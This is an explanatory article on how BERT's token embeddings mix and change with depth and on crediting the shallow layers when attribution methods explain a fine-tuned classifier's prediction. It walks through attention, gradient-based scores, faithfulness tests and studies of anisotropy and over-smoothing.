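# How BERT's token embeddings change with depth, and how to credit its shallow layers when explaining a prediction

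## What is a token embedding in BERT, and what does it mean to explain a prediction?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. It turns each word of a text into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and recomputes those vectors in a series of steps called layers. A transformer is a type of neural network, and "bidirectional" means that a word's vector can draw on the words both before and after it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, chiefly by hiding words and adjusting the model until it predicted them well. Anyone can then fine-tune the model for a single task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, by adding a small output layer and training further on labelled examples.

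BERT-base, the smaller of the two versions that Devlin and colleagues described, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Nobody can tell why the model made a prediction by reading that many parameters, so researchers have devised methods that give each input word a score for its part in the prediction. Many of these methods compute scores at every layer and then combine them. According to a much-repeated claim, the vectors of a text's different words carry similar information in the deep layers, those near the output. If so, a method that multiplies scores across layers, such as attention rollout, would hide what the shallow layers near the input contributed.

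*AttCAT*, by Qiang, Pan and colleagues, makes both halves of this claim about BERT-base and introduces an explanation method. The first half goes back to *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), by Abnar and Zuidema, who wrote that deeper embeddings "may all carry similar information". They studied a small six-layer model they had trained themselves, not BERT.

### From a sentence to its input vectors

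Suppose a copy of BERT-base, fine-tuned to label reviews as positive or negative, is given the sentence "i do not like this movie", an example from Qiang and colleagues. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units in BERT's vocabulary. The standard vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, according to the *BERT* documentation from Hugging Face, a company whose software many researchers use to run the model. All six words here are common enough to have their own entries, but a rarer word such as "flightless" becomes two tokens, "flight" and "##less". The tokenizer then puts a special token, [CLS], before the sentence and another, [SEP], after it, which makes eight tokens.

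Each token gets three vectors of 768 numbers from tables that BERT learned in training: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second text when the input is a pair. Their sum is the input embedding, or layer 0. At this stage, the vector for "like" is the same as it would be in "i do also like this movie", because it contains no information about the neighboring "not". Only the layers that follow can add that information.

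Each layer replaces the eight vectors with eight new ones. The token embedding at a given layer, also called the hidden state, is the vector that layer outputs at one position. For BERT-base, Hugging Face's software can return 13 sets of these vectors, one for the input and one for each of the 12 layers.

### One encoder layer, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the layer's design for machine translation. The layer has two parts, self-attention and a feed-forward network.

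Self-attention runs in 12 parallel units, or heads. Each head multiplies every token embedding by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value, all vectors of 64 numbers. To update "like", the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each of the eight tokens (it multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of 64. A function called softmax then turns the eight results into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output for "like" is the sum of the eight value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once, the formula is

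Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is 64. The softmax part is the attention matrix. It has eight rows and eight columns here; row i holds the weights for updating token i, and each row sums to one. One head's row for "like" might have 0.5 for "not", 0.2 for "like" itself and 0.05 for each of the other six.

Attention weights are popular as explanations largely because they are easy to extract and plot. But a weight alone doesn't measure a token's contribution, because value vectors differ in length. A weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 20 adds more than a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1. Another problem is that infinitely many sets of weights can produce exactly the same output when a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions, as *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues,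 2019) proved.

The layer then joins the 12 heads' outputs end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies them by another learned matrix. It adds the result to the incoming embedding. This addition, called the residual connection, links each position directly to its own earlier vector. Layer normalisation then shifts and rescales the 768 numbers to a standard mean and spread before applying a learned scale and offset. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole step as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the incoming vector and Sublayer is self-attention here.

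The feed-forward network expands each vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it back to 768. A second residual connection and a second layer normalisation follow. The feed-forward network processes each position separately with the same parameters, so information passes between tokens only in the attention step.

### What the classifier reads

Layer 12 outputs eight vectors, and the sentiment classifier uses only the one at the [CLS] position, C. Devlin and colleagues compute the label probabilities as softmax(CWᵀ), where W is a small learned matrix with one row per label. Hugging Face's version first passes C through another linear layer and a tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. In both versions, replacing the layer-12 vector for "not" with random numbers would not change the predicted probability.

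Attention must therefore carry any contribution from "not" to the [CLS] position, in layer 12 at the latest. The contribution may go there directly, or it may go through another token. For example, "not" may change the vector for "like" in layer 3, which then changes the [CLS] vector in layer 9. An eight-token sentence has 8¹¹ routes, about 8.6 billion, from any one input token to the final [CLS] vector, even without counting attention heads separately.

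Some tasks have no such bottleneck. Devlin and colleagues feed the final vectors of all the tokens to the output layer when the task is to find the answer to a question in a passage or to pick out names.

### Credit for a prediction

An attribution score measures how much an input token contributed to a prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution formally. Let F be the function the network computes, x the input and x′ a baseline. An attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to x′. The baseline represents the absence of the input, because crediting something means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. For text, they suggest an all-zero embedding. Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.95 for the example sentence and 0.50 for the baseline. Some methods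 guarantee that the scores add up to the difference, 0.45. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and raw attention weights are not guaranteed to have it.

Many methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one number in the input changes very slightly. Each token has 768 input numbers and so 768 rates. Brunner and colleagues reduce them to a single score by taking the length of that vector of rates. Another common choice is to multiply each rate by its input number and add up the products, which gives a score that can be negative. A gradient can be zero even when the input matters, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although raising x from 0 to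 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. Layer 12 has zero gradients for a different reason. Because the prediction is read only from [CLS], the gradient there is exactly zero for every other position, however important the word at that position was.

Two questions are easily confused: which input token mattered, and at which layer its information entered the vectors that the prediction depends on. If deleting "not" flips the prediction, the word mattered, but it could have had its effect in layer 2, by changing the vector for "like", or in layer 11, by passing straight into [CLS]. Conversely, an engineer could find that switching off layer 2 ruins the prediction and still not know which word was responsible. So the complaint that a method hides the shallow layers can mean that some word gets too little credit, or only that the scores don't show the layer.

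### A position is not a word

A score for the fifth position at layer 8 applies to the vector at that position. In the example sentence the fifth token is "like", but by layer 8 its vector also contains information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each BERT-base embedding comes from the input token at the same position, and found a median share of only 14.4% at layer 6. A high score for the "like" position may therefore be largely due to "not".

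Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how much this distorts interpretations of the attention weights. They ran 1,800 inputs of at most 64 tokens through BERT-base without fine-tuning and used gradients to estimate what contributed to each head's output. When they traced the output back only to the vectors entering the same layer, the estimates had a correlation above 0.85 with the attention weights for 90% of the heads. The correlation fell with depth when they traced the output back to the input tokens instead. It was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and below 0.25 for the median head in the last four layers.

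The [SEP] token illustrates the problem. Many heads give it large weights, which seems odd for an end marker. Pascual and colleagues found that its vector in the intermediate layers holds general context from the text, so a head with a large weight on [SEP] is in effect collecting information about the other words. Brunner and colleagues similarly object to adding up the attention that one position receives over several layers, because the position may hold a different mixture of information in each.

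### How to test the scores

Attribution scores can't be checked against known correct answers, so researchers test them for faithfulness, which *Contrast-CAT* (2025) defines as how accurately the scores reflect each token's actual influence on the model's prediction. Faithful scores may not look sensible to a person. If a classifier relies on full stops, for example, a faithful method gives full stops high scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, so a method can rank above another method on one measure but below it on a different one.

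The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops when the highest-scored words are deleted. Qiang and colleagues delete the top k% of words in each text, average the drop over all texts, and report the mean over a range of values of k. For example, if the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60 with 20% of the words deleted and to 0.35 with 40% deleted, the drops are 0.35 and 0.60, and the AOPC is their mean, 0.475. A higher AOPC is better. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses a similar measure called comprehensiveness and pairs it with sufficiency, which keeps only the top-scored tokens. *Contrast-CAT* also runs the test in reverse, deleting the lowest-scored tokens first, in which case a good method should produce a small drop.

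Qiang and colleagues compute their log-odds measure by replacing the top-scored words with padding tokens and taking the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Lower scores are better. A fall from 0.95 to 0.35 gives ln(0.35/0.95), or about −1.0. The name is misleading, because the measure is a log ratio of probabilities; the log-odds in this example would change by about −3.6. Because the logarithm has no lower bound, a single text whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.001 scores −6.9 and can outweigh several ordinary texts in the average.

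Both measures share a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues described for images. The probability may drop simply because the damaged input, such as a review with half its words missing, is unlike anything the network was trained on. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) therefore adds a gentler test, which randomly zeroes some of the numbers in each token's embedding, depending on the token's score, but leaves the token in place. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that masking and replacement can give different results, so a comparison is fair only if all methods are tested with the same kind of damage.

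AOPC scores from different models are not comparable either. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) showed with toy models that the highest and lowest scores a method can reach depend on the model's inner workings. One such limit is arithmetic, since a prediction that starts at 0.60 cannot drop by more than 0.60. Comparing methods on the same model avoids this problem.

Blank-out, as used by Abnar and Zuidema, replaces each token in turn with the marker for an unknown word and measures the change in the probability of the correct class. If blanking "not" lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.20 and blanking "movie" lowers it to 0.93, their scores are 0.75 and 0.02. The method is simple and direct, but it can miss redundancy. If a review says both "dull" and "boring", either word may be enough for the prediction, so blanking one of them may change little.

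Blank-out and the gradient each give every token a score, so either can provide a reference ranking for evaluating another method. Abnar and Zuidema use both this way and compare the rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the tokens in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. If two methods rank four words the same except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.8. A high correlation shows only that a method agrees with the reference. Where the output is flat, as in the ReLU example, a method that ranks the tokens correctly can still correlate poorly with the gradients.

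## How much of the original word survives in the deeper layers?

If every position in a text ends up carrying similar information, each one must lose much of what set it apart, which is mainly its own word. By layer 12, attention has mixed information from the other tokens into each vector twelve times. Researchers' estimates of how much of the word remains range from under 5% to 93%, mostly because they measure different things.

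### One word in many contexts

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors that BERT-base and two other models give to the same word in different sentences. If a layer ignored context, the vector for "dog" would be the same in all of them. Self-similarity measures how far this is from being true:

SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² − n) · Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(vⱼ, vₖ)

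Here v₁ to vₙ are one layer's vectors for the word w in n contexts. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a word occurs three times and the pairwise cosines are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its self-similarity is their average, 0.7.

Vectors of unrelated words also tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average cosine between randomly chosen words at the same layer. If that average is 0.4, the score of 0.7 becomes 0.3. After this adjustment, self-similarity in BERT falls with depth, so the deeper vectors depend more on context. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" have some of the lowest scores, even though they have few meanings, because they appear in many different contexts. This suggests that BERT does more than assign each word one of a few dictionary senses.

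A second measure, maximum explainable variance, shows how well one fixed vector could replace all of a word's vectors. Ethayarajh stacked the vectors into a matrix with singular values σᵢ and computed σ₁² / Σσᵢ². The singular values measure how far the vectors extend in different directions, so the ratio is the share of the variance that the single best direction accounts for. After a similar adjustment for anisotropy, the average was below 5% in every layer.

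The figure of less than 5% is best read as a share of the variation around the word's average vector, not as the share of the word that survives. If vectors of equal length have an average cosine of 0.6, one direction must account for at least 60% of their total squared length. The vectors for "dog" can have a lot in common even though the differences between them go in many directions. Ethayarajh's own results support this reading. When he used the best single direction as a fixed vector for each word, layer 12 scored 0.233 on SimLex-999, a test of word similarity. That was below layer 1's 0.315 but above the 0.194 of GloVe, a widely used set of fixed word vectors.

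The fall in self-similarity may also be partly an artefact. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a handful of dimensions dominate the cosines in models such as BERT, and that self-similarity was consistently high across all layers once the five most dominant dimensions were removed. Suppose two vectors for "dog" have a cosine of 0.6 and two unrelated words have a cosine of 0.1, a gap of 0.5. If we give every vector the same large value in one extra dimension, so that this dimension makes up 90% of its squared length, the cosines become 0.96 and 0.91. The gap shrinks to 0.05 although the other dimensions haven't changed.

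### Can the word still be recovered?

Brunner and colleagues tried to recover the input token from each embedding. They ran 408 examples, containing 21,723 tokens, through BERT-base without fine-tuning. The examples came from MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether a model recognises paraphrases. For each layer, they trained a function to turn an embedding back into an input vector, then found the input vector in the same example that was nearest to the output. They counted a token as identifiable if the nearest vector was its own. They tested the functions on examples that weren't used for training.

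Guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time. When compared directly with the input vectors, without a trained function, the embeddings stayed close to their own up to layer 4, and then the success rate fell steadily. With a linear map (multiplication by a learned matrix), the rate at layer 12 was still 93%. Most of the decline in the direct comparison therefore comes from a change in how the vectors encode the word, which a single matrix can largely undo.

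The encoding changes gradually. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 identified 94% there and did even better on most earlier layers. The information the layer-12 map uses is evidently present from early on, while some of what the layer-1 map uses is lost or altered by the later layers.

The 93% needs some qualification because the map only has to pick the right token from a few dozen, not from the whole vocabulary. The input vectors also include position, so a map could succeed partly by recovering where the token was. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, so position probably doesn't explain the whole result.

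The original word may also be recoverable because the surrounding words make it predictable. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained a six-layer model on BERT's task of predicting hidden words. They estimated how much information each embedding contains about its input token, and found that it fell at first but rose again in the top two layers. They concluded that the regained information came from other tokens. This fits the training task, in which the model has to use the final vector at a hidden position to predict the missing word from its context. Brunner and colleagues' identification rates for BERT-base declined with depth, with no comparable rise. Still, "like" may be recoverable from a deep vector partly because it is a good guess in that sentence, and a recovery test can't separate information kept from the original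 word from information supplied by its context.

### How much of the vector comes from the word?

Being able to recover a word doesn't show how much it contributes. For that, Brunner and colleagues introduced Hidden Token Attribution, the gradient method behind the 14.4% median share at layer 6. The contribution of input token i to the embedding at position j in layer ℓ is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

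where eⱼ is the embedding at layer ℓ and xᵢ is the input vector. The norm ‖·‖ reduces all the rates of change in the derivative to one size, and dividing by the total makes the contributions to each embedding add up to one.

| Layer | Median contribution of a position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

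A token's contribution to its own embedding falls by about two-thirds between layers 1 and 12, but the token is still the largest single contributor at 70% of positions in layer 12. This is possible because the rest of the contribution is spread over many other tokens. In an example with 58 tokens, an own-token share of 10.7% leaves an average of about 1.6% for each of the other 57, although together they outweigh it by about eight to one.

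From layer 4 onwards, the vectors for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs retain more of the original word than those for determiners and prepositions, which agrees with Ethayarajh's finding about "the" and "of". Most of the context comes from nearby tokens, though the share from distant tokens grows in the deeper layers. In a sentence about a business that "doesn't fit" a company's growth strategy, the vector for "fit" draws first on neighbouring tokens and in later layers on "strategy", its object.

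These percentages are shares of sensitivity to very small changes, so they don't mean that 10.7% of the vector is "the word". Pascual and colleagues found that the method agrees closely with attention weights inside single heads, which supports it, but that check covers only one step, not twelve layers. The shares also depend on text length, and were slightly higher on CoLA, a dataset whose sentences average 11 tokens.

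Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, took a different approach, which uses the fact that each layer adds to what it receives. They wrote every BERT embedding as an exact sum of four vectors:

e = i + h + f + c

Here i is the input embedding after rescaling by layer normalisation, h is everything the attention heads added, f is everything the feed-forward networks added, and c is the sum of the learned constants and other offsets. Each term's share is its dot product with e, divided by the squared length of e, and the four shares add up to one. The input's share dominates at first but falls to 0.045 at layer 12. The average share from attention never exceeds 0.3, while the feed-forward networks account for 0.4 or more at most layers.

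The 4.5% is lower than the 10.7% because it counts only what the residual connections carry straight through. If the word "like" causes a feed-forward network at layer 3 to add a vector, that vector still counts toward f. Hidden Token Attribution includes such indirect effects. Mickus and colleagues warn that the four terms are not independent.

### What the deeper vectors hold

Different properties of a text fade at different speeds, and some become easier to detect with depth. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, showed this with probing classifiers, small models trained to predict some property of a sentence from BERT's embeddings. At each layer, they averaged the embeddings of all the tokens except [CLS] and trained a classifier on the result. BERT itself stayed as it was after pretraining.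 The classifiers reached these accuracies:

| What the classifier predicts | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the sentence | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Tense of the main verb | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Whether the object is singular or plural | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Whether two adjacent words have changed places | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
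| Whether two clauses have changed places | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Sentence length becomes much harder to recover in the deeper layers, which fits the idea that information about position fades. Tense and number stay about as easy to recover. Scores on the two tests of word and clause order start near 0.5, the level expected from guessing, and improve as attention combines information from different positions.

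Mohebbi and colleagues then worked out which positions each classifier relied on. Their saliency score for token i is the dot product (∂y/∂h̄) · hᵢ, where y is the probability of the correct answer, h̄ is the average embedding and hᵢ is the token's own embedding. The scores concentrated on a few tokens. In the deeper layers, [SEP] and the full stop contributed most to the estimate of sentence length. Word endings such as "##ed" and "##s" mattered for tense, while articles and "##s" mattered for number.

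A token can gain information from context without losing its identity. For example, BERT uses the same input vector for the ending "##s" in plural nouns and present-tense verbs, but in the deeper layers the token's vectors form two separate clusters, one for each use.

Reversing the clauses in "the glass broke and i cut myself" makes the order of events odd but leaves the sentence grammatical. When Mohebbi and colleagues reversed such clauses, the embeddings of "and" and "but" changed considerably in the deeper layers, while those of the other words hardly changed. A high score for "and" at layer 9 could therefore reflect the order of the clauses more than the word itself.

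These saliency scores explain the added classifiers, and BERT may not use the same information in its own predictions. Still, the classifiers seem to pick up real regularities in the embeddings. When Mohebbi and colleagues retrained the classifiers on a tenth of the data, the new saliency scores had average correlations of 0.60 to 0.84 with the old ones, depending on the task.

### What fine-tuning changes

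Most of these measurements come from BERT before fine-tuning, but people usually want explanations of a fine-tuned model. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared the two models. They took 5,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity of every pair in each model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means the tokens have the same arrangement in both models.

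On Wikipedia sentences, a model fine-tuned on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, still had a correlation of 0.84 at layer 11. A model fine-tuned to find answers in a passage resembled the original up to layer 7, then diverged sharply. Training on grammatical parsing changed the embeddings from layer 4 or 5 onwards. The MNLI and question-answering models changed more on text from their own tasks than on Wikipedia.

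In other studies, too, most of the change is near the output. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) found strong effects in the top layers and almost none in the lower ones. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) also found larger changes in the higher layers, but described even those as slight.

Fine-tuning seems to weaken the link to the original word further. Mickus and colleagues found a lower input share in two fine-tuned models than in the original. Brunner and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two classification tasks and tested how well they could match each token's vector before a single layer to its vector after it. At the last layer, matching by distance became much less reliable, while matching by angle declined far less. They suggest that the last layer behaves differently because these tasks use only its [CLS]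 vector. Training therefore doesn't reward the other positions in that layer for preserving their words.

### Can the first layers stand in for an explanation?

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, argue that their experiments support basing explanations on shallow embeddings, which stay closest to the input. They took a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews and, in 500 of the reviews, replaced individual tokens with the most similar token in the vocabulary. They kept the five replacements per review that changed the input embedding least and measured how far the embeddings moved at each layer. The shifts grew with depth, except at the last layer.

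The replacements were meant to be near-synonyms, but most of the affected tokens were punctuation marks and numbers, which probably matter little to whether a review is positive. Larger shifts suggest, if anything, that the effect of a small change spreads as it passes through the network, not that the deep layers have lost the input. The distances are also hard to compare between layers because Conti and colleagues didn't scale them by the typical length of the vectors at each layer.

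They also followed the word "ashamed" through one negative review. At each layer, they looked for the vocabulary token whose input vector was closest to the embedding at that position. Up to layer 9, the closest token was "ashamed" itself. At layer 10 it came second to [SEP], and at layers 11 and 12 it was no longer in the top five. This test compares vectors directly, without a trained map. Brunner and colleagues also saw a decline on this kind of test, but a linear map still recovered 93% of tokens, so "ashamed" may still be recoverable. Its layer-12 vector has no effect on the prediction in any case.

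The bigger problem is that Conti and colleagues didn't measure the effect on predictions. An embedding can be close to its input word without the prediction depending on that word. In the extreme case, layer 0, every word is perfectly recoverable, but the vectors contain no information about which words the classifier will use.

We could fine-tune one copy of BERT to detect negative reviews and another to detect mentions of money. Given a review that says someone "should be ashamed of himself for taking money", the first model might rely on "ashamed" and the second on "money". If fine-tuning barely changes the shallow layers, each word's shallow vector is nearly the same in both models, so we can't tell from those vectors alone which word each model relied on.

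Merchant and colleagues removed BERT's upper layers before fine-tuning and found that three layers were enough for accuracy comparable to the full model's on MNLI, and five for finding answers in a passage. A few layers can therefore be enough when a model is fine-tuned with only those layers, but the full model may still use its upper layers and rely on different words.

An advantage of using shallow layers for explanations is that a score for a position there is still largely a score for a word. But the score has to reflect what the rest of the network does with that position. The gradient of the prediction with respect to a layer-1 embedding, for example, is computed through all eleven layers above it.

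## Do the words of a sentence become more alike with depth, and why?

A token's vector can lose much of its original word without coming to resemble the other vectors in the sentence. Varying with context is one property, and resembling the neighbouring vectors is another. Suppose two models each process two sentences that contain "dog" and "ran". If the vectors have only two dimensions, an angle is enough to describe the direction of each one:

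| | "dog", sentence 1 | "ran", sentence 1 | "dog", sentence 2 | "ran", sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0° | 90° | 45° | 135° |
| Model B | 0° | 10° | 45° | 55° |

In both models, each word's vector turns by 45 degrees from one sentence to the other, so self-similarity is 0.71 in both. But the cosine between the two words of a sentence is 0 in model A and 0.98 in model B. BERT's self-similarity falls with depth, which is compatible with either pattern, so we have to compare words within a sentence to find out which one BERT follows.

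### Measurements that show the words converging

Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *PoWER-BERT*, wanted to speed up BERT-base by dropping vectors that had become redundant. They ran sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, through the model. At each layer, they averaged the cosine similarity of the output vectors over all pairs and inputs. The average rose with depth, which they attribute to a "diffusion of information" through attention.

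One problem is padding. Goyal and colleagues pad short inputs to a uniform length N, and they describe the average as covering all pairs among the N positions. If the average includes the padding, most of the pairs are not pairs of words. A 20-token sentence padded to 128 positions has 8,128 pairs, of which 190 are pairs of real tokens.

When they also made the prediction from positions other than [CLS], accuracy fell by only 1.2% on average, from 92.43%. This is good evidence that information about sentiment reaches every position, but the vectors don't have to be alike for that to happen. For example, a classifier that uses only the first number gives the same answer for (3, 10, 0) and (3, 0, 10), even though their cosine is 0.08.

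The speed-up is similarly limited as evidence that the vectors become alike. In one example, Goyal and colleagues keep 80 of 128 vectors after layer 1, 20 after layer 9 and 3 after layer 12. Their method made BERT-base up to 4.5 times faster with less than a 1% loss in accuracy. But once the [CLS] vector has collected the information needed for the prediction, the other vectors can be removed whether or not they resemble each other.

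Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph*, measured the same average cosine in 12-layer versions of BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They had fine-tuned all three models to find answers in a passage, and used Wikipedia biographies as input. In the last layer, the average was above 0.9 for RoBERTa and ALBERT. The researchers also plotted a curve for BERT but didn't state its value.

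They call the convergence over-smoothing and argue that it harms predictions. In an ALBERT model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, both the cosine similarity and the error rate were lowest at layer 10 and higher at layers 11 and 12. This is only weak evidence that over-smoothing causes errors, since many other things change between layers. The result also shows that similarity needn't rise steadily with depth.

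### Subtracting what all texts share

Ethayarajh reached the opposite conclusion for BERT. He took 500 sentences and compared each word's vector with the mean vector of its sentence:

IntraSim(s) = 1/n · Σᵢ cos(s̄, vᵢ)

where v₁ to vₙ are the word vectors at one layer and s̄ is their mean. He then subtracted the average cosine between randomly chosen words at the same layer, as he did for self-similarity. After this adjustment, the words of a sentence drifted apart in BERT's upper layers, with layer 12 an exception. In ELMo, an older model built from a different kind of network, they drew closer together.

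Raw cosines can rise with depth while adjusted ones fall. *All Bark and No Bite* reports that the average cosine between random words in BERT is 0.283 at layer 4 and 0.506 at layer 11. Suppose the words of one sentence have an average cosine of 0.45 at layer 4 and 0.60 at layer 11. The raw cosine rises by 0.15, but the adjusted cosine, which is the excess over random words, falls from about 0.17 to 0.09.

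The adjusted figure is more relevant to the claim about deep layers. A component shared by every vector in a layer is the same for a film review and a recipe, so it can't be information exchanged among the words of a particular sentence.

Ethayarajh's adjustment has a flaw, however. He compared each word with a mean but subtracted a baseline for pairs of words. The mean includes the word itself and evens out the differences among the others, so cosines with it are higher than cosines between pairs. For n vectors of equal length whose average pairwise cosine is c, the measure works out as

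IntraSim = √(c + (1 − c)/n)

Imagine a 20-word sentence whose words are exactly as similar as random words at every layer. Using the baselines from *All Bark and No Bite*, the formula gives these scores:

| Layer | Average cosine of random words | IntraSim | IntraSim after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.283 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 11 | 0.506 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.370 | 0.63 | 0.26 |

The adjusted score should be zero at every layer, but it is positive, falls towards layer 11 and rises again at layer 12, the same pattern that Ethayarajh reported. Real vectors differ in length, and his curve may fall further than this one, so the drift could still be partly real, but the direction of the curve alone can't show whether it is.

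### One dimension out of 768

Most of the similarity between random words in BERT comes from a single number in each vector. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so *All Bark and No Bite* could calculate how much each dimension adds to the average. The sample was 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The last column here is the average cosine minus the largest dimension's part:

| Layer | Average cosine of random words | Share from the largest dimension | Contribution of the other 767 |
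|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 | 16% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.154 | 54% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.283 | 78% | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.326 | 67% | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.370 | 69% | 0.12 |

The average cosine is almost eight times higher at layer 11 than at layer 0. Nearly all of the increase comes from one dimension, since the other 767 contribute about the same at both layers. At layer 11, that dimension also largely determines which pairs look similar. Cosines computed without it account for only 4.6% of the variance in the original cosines there, compared with 99.9% at layer 0.

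These dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. To see whether the models depend on them, *All Bark and No Bite* zeroed each dimension in the last four layers, one at a time, and measured the change in the models' word predictions. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions, although this mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer than in the other models' final layers.

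The problem is worse in RoBERTa. Before fine-tuning, randomly chosen words have an average cosine similarity of 0.745 in its last layer, and three dimensions account for more than 94% of that. Shi and colleagues found similarity above 0.9 in their fine-tuned RoBERTa, but much of it may therefore be unrelated to the words being in the same text.

When *All Bark and No Bite* removed the five most dominant dimensions and repeated Ethayarajh's analysis, intra-sentence similarity (IntraSim) rose steadily with depth in every model, including BERT. So the words of a sentence seem to become more alike in the remaining dimensions. The change may be small, though, because IntraSim exaggerates differences when similarity is low. For 20 words, an increase in the average pairwise cosine from 0.05 to 0.15 raises IntraSim from 0.31 to 0.44.

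### What a high cosine leaves open

More recent work on BERT-type encoders gives further reason not to read a high cosine as shared information. *MOOSComp* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that shortens long prompts by labelling each token "preserve" or "discard". The tool runs on XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of BERT. The average cosine between tokens with different labels rose quickly with depth and was close to 1 in the last layer. Training on the labels lowered the similarity in the later layers, but it stayed high in the last one.

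The tool can evidently distinguish the two kinds of token, so a cosine near 1 does not mean that the vectors are interchangeable. A small difference is enough for a classifier if it is consistent. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but the sign of the second number separates them. Zhou and colleagues added a training penalty for similar vectors and a new way of rescuing rare tokens, which together raised a word-overlap score on meeting transcripts only from 54.50 to 54.72.

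*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared multilingual BERT with XLM-RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra on 1,000 sentences in each of six languages. The cosine similarity between words in the same sentence was higher on average in the three newer models than in BERT, where it also varied more.

Nastase and Merlo then tested whether cosine predicts how much information two vectors share. For each sentence, they compared the [CLS] vector with the average of the other tokens' vectors on 216 language tasks. In Electra, the two vectors were almost at right angles, but their average performance on grammar and meaning was very similar. A system trained to detect phrase structure from one kind of vector also worked on the other. In XLM-RoBERTa, the vectors were close together but performed very differently. They conclude that linguistic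 information is in weighted combinations of dimensions, which cosine doesn't reveal.

### Why attention alone makes tokens alike

We can expect tokens to become more alike with depth because attention is a form of averaging, and repeated averaging removes differences. For example, if two tokens are represented by the numbers 10 and 0, and the attention matrix has the rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the first step gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 for the first token and 4 for the second. Applying the same matrix again gives 6.1 and 5.2, then 5.83 and 5.56. The gap shrinks by 70% each time, and both numbers approach 5.71.

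*Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2023) describes this process as a random walk. A walker moves from token to token, choosing each step with the probabilities in the attention matrix. In the long run, the walker spends 4/7 of the time at the first token and 3/7 at the second, and those are the weights of the average that both tokens approach (4/7 × 10 = 5.71). The result assumes the same attention matrix at every step. Nguyen and colleagues also measured convergence in trained models, but those were image models, where the average cosine similarity between tokens reached about 0.9 in the last two layers.

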